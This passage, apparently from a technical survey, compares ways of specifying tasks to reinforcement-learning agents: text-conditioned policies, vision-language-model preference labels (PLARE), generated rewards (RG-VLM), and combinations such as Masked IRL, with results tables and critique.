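Zhang and colleagues built two versions, one with a transformer policy and one with a diffusion policy, which generates a short plan by gradually removing noise. They compared both with two imitation methods that also take instructions, BC-Z and BAKU, and with three methods that use no text, CSRO, UNICORN and Algorithm Distillation. The table shows average returns on held-out tasks. For each problem, it includes only the better imitation method and the best method without text.

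| Problem | Transformer version | Diffusion version | Best other method with text | Best method without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | −7.2 | −8.4 | −15.5 | −11.4 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −70.3 | −60.4 | −104.5 | −92.6 |
| Ant, direction | 970.3 | 570.6 | 786.9 | 407.3 |
| Meta-World | 1274.5 | 1376.4 | 1187.6 | 1005.2 |

The methods without text were at a disadvantage because they started each new task with no information about its goal. BC-Z and BAKU are fairer comparisons, and the Text-to-Decision Agent beat them in every case except with its diffusion version on the ant. In a separate comparison on the ant, the transformer version scored 963, compared with 792 when its language model was unaligned and 243 when it had no text. Most of the gain therefore came from having the instruction, and a smaller part came from alignment.

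The size of the lead is less certain. The Text-to-Decision Agent earned less on Meta-World when Zhao and colleagues ran it as a baseline, though their data may have differed. The held-out tasks also come from the same families as the training tasks, so a "new" instruction may be little more than a familiar sentence with a different number. If so, the language model is mainly a convenient way for the user to enter that number.

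The training data also still contains rewards. The trajectory encoder takes them as input, its decoder predicts them, and the policy's input includes the return still to be earned. Zhang and colleagues collected the data by training a separate agent with reward on every training task. In a new task, the instruction replaces reward as evidence about the objective, but someone still has to choose a target return for the policy.

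### Instructions turned into labels

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can also compare recordings with an instruction and produce the labels that a person would otherwise have to give.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, use Google's Gemini to compare recordings. Their method, PLARE, shows the model the first, middle and last images of two segments. The model first describes and compares the segments, and then a second query asks which did the task better. PLARE discards ties and trains a policy directly on the remaining answers. It scores each segment by

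Σₜ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is a scaling constant, so a segment scores higher when the policy is more likely to take the same actions. Training raises the scores of preferred segments relative to the others, using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. As with ICPO, this avoids the need for a separate reward model.

Gemini made 10,000 comparisons for each of four Meta-World tasks, taking about ten hours per task. A person spending ten seconds on each comparison would have needed about 28 hours per task. Luu and colleagues measured labelling errors by checking Gemini's answers against comparisons based on the true reward.

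| Task | Gemini's labels correct | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a safe door | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 78.3% |

Copying all the recorded actions succeeded 51.9% of the time, so the labels were useful despite their errors. The labels were about equally accurate on the drawer, the hole and the door, but their errors lowered the success rate by anywhere from 2 to 19 percentage points. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much the errors reduce success. Mistakes about two nearly equal segments should matter little, while a consistent preference for the wrong movement could matter a great deal, and the study doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake.

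PLARE also relied on 2,500 recorded episodes per task, about half of them successful. It had to pick out the good attempts, which is easier than learning to do something nobody had recorded. Some instructions were also close to reward functions, such as the one for sweeping, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole".

Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to generate numerical rewards instead. Their method, RG-VLM, gives Gemini 1.5 Pro eight steps at a time, and the model scores each action from 0 to 10 for how much it helps carry out the instruction. They applied it to 73,000 recorded trajectories from ALFRED, a simulated home in which agents carry out household instructions.

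Agents trained on Gemini's scores, plus a reward of 1 at the end of each trajectory, completed 1.12 to 3.15 times as much of their tasks as agents trained on rewards from other vision-language methods. Starting from a random position reduced these agents' performance by 39%, compared with 50% for agents trained on the final reward alone. Adding the final reward to Gemini's scores raised returns by 14% on average.

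Lee and colleagues checked for errors much less directly than Luu and colleagues did. They report that Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93.4% accurate at judging task completion on 500 trajectories, but give no accuracy for the scores of individual steps that the agent learns from. They also assume that every trajectory in their dataset completes its instruction. If the 500 came from that dataset, a model that always answered "complete" would have scored 100%.

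Both studies used Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. Neither study gave its labels to a context encoder. An encoder trained on true rewards could misread scores from 0 to 10 just as it could misread a person's ratings.

### What each channel requires

| Channel | What a person does for a new task | What earlier training needs | Objectives it expresses badly |
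|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | Scores states or steps | Rewards for many tasks, or a designer's guess at likely rewards | Those that people can't score consistently |
| Comparisons | Chooses between pairs | Related tasks, or a pre-trained family of policies | Exact quantities, and differences too small to see |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Demonstrations of related tasks, or unlabelled exploration | Tasks the person can't perform, and reasons behind a route |
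| Instruction to the policy | Writes a sentence | Descriptions paired with data that contain rewards | Styles of movement that are hard to put into words |
| Labels from a vision-language model | Writes a sentence and provides recordings | A large pre-trained model | Anything that a few images don't show, such as force |

These channels have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. If a demonstration d and an instruction l are independent once the task w is fixed, the posterior formula simply gains a factor for each:

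p(w | d, l) ∝ p(w) · p(d | w) · p(l | w)

*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations and instructions less formally. A language model uses a demonstration and its instruction to identify which parts of the state are relevant. Training then penalizes the learned reward function if its output changes with the irrelevant parts. Suppose a person keeps a cup low while carrying it around a laptop, and the instruction is "stay away from the laptop". The demonstration alone could mean that the cup's height matters, but the instruction suggests that only its distance from the laptop does. The language model also uses the demonstration to clarify instructions that are too vague.

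CoTA-DT combines an instruction with rewards from experience. When no reward is available, an agent could combine the instruction with comparisons instead. In the four-place example, an instruction to go to "one of the places by the window" might rule out A and B. The agent would then need one correct comparison, between C and D, rather than two to identify the goal.
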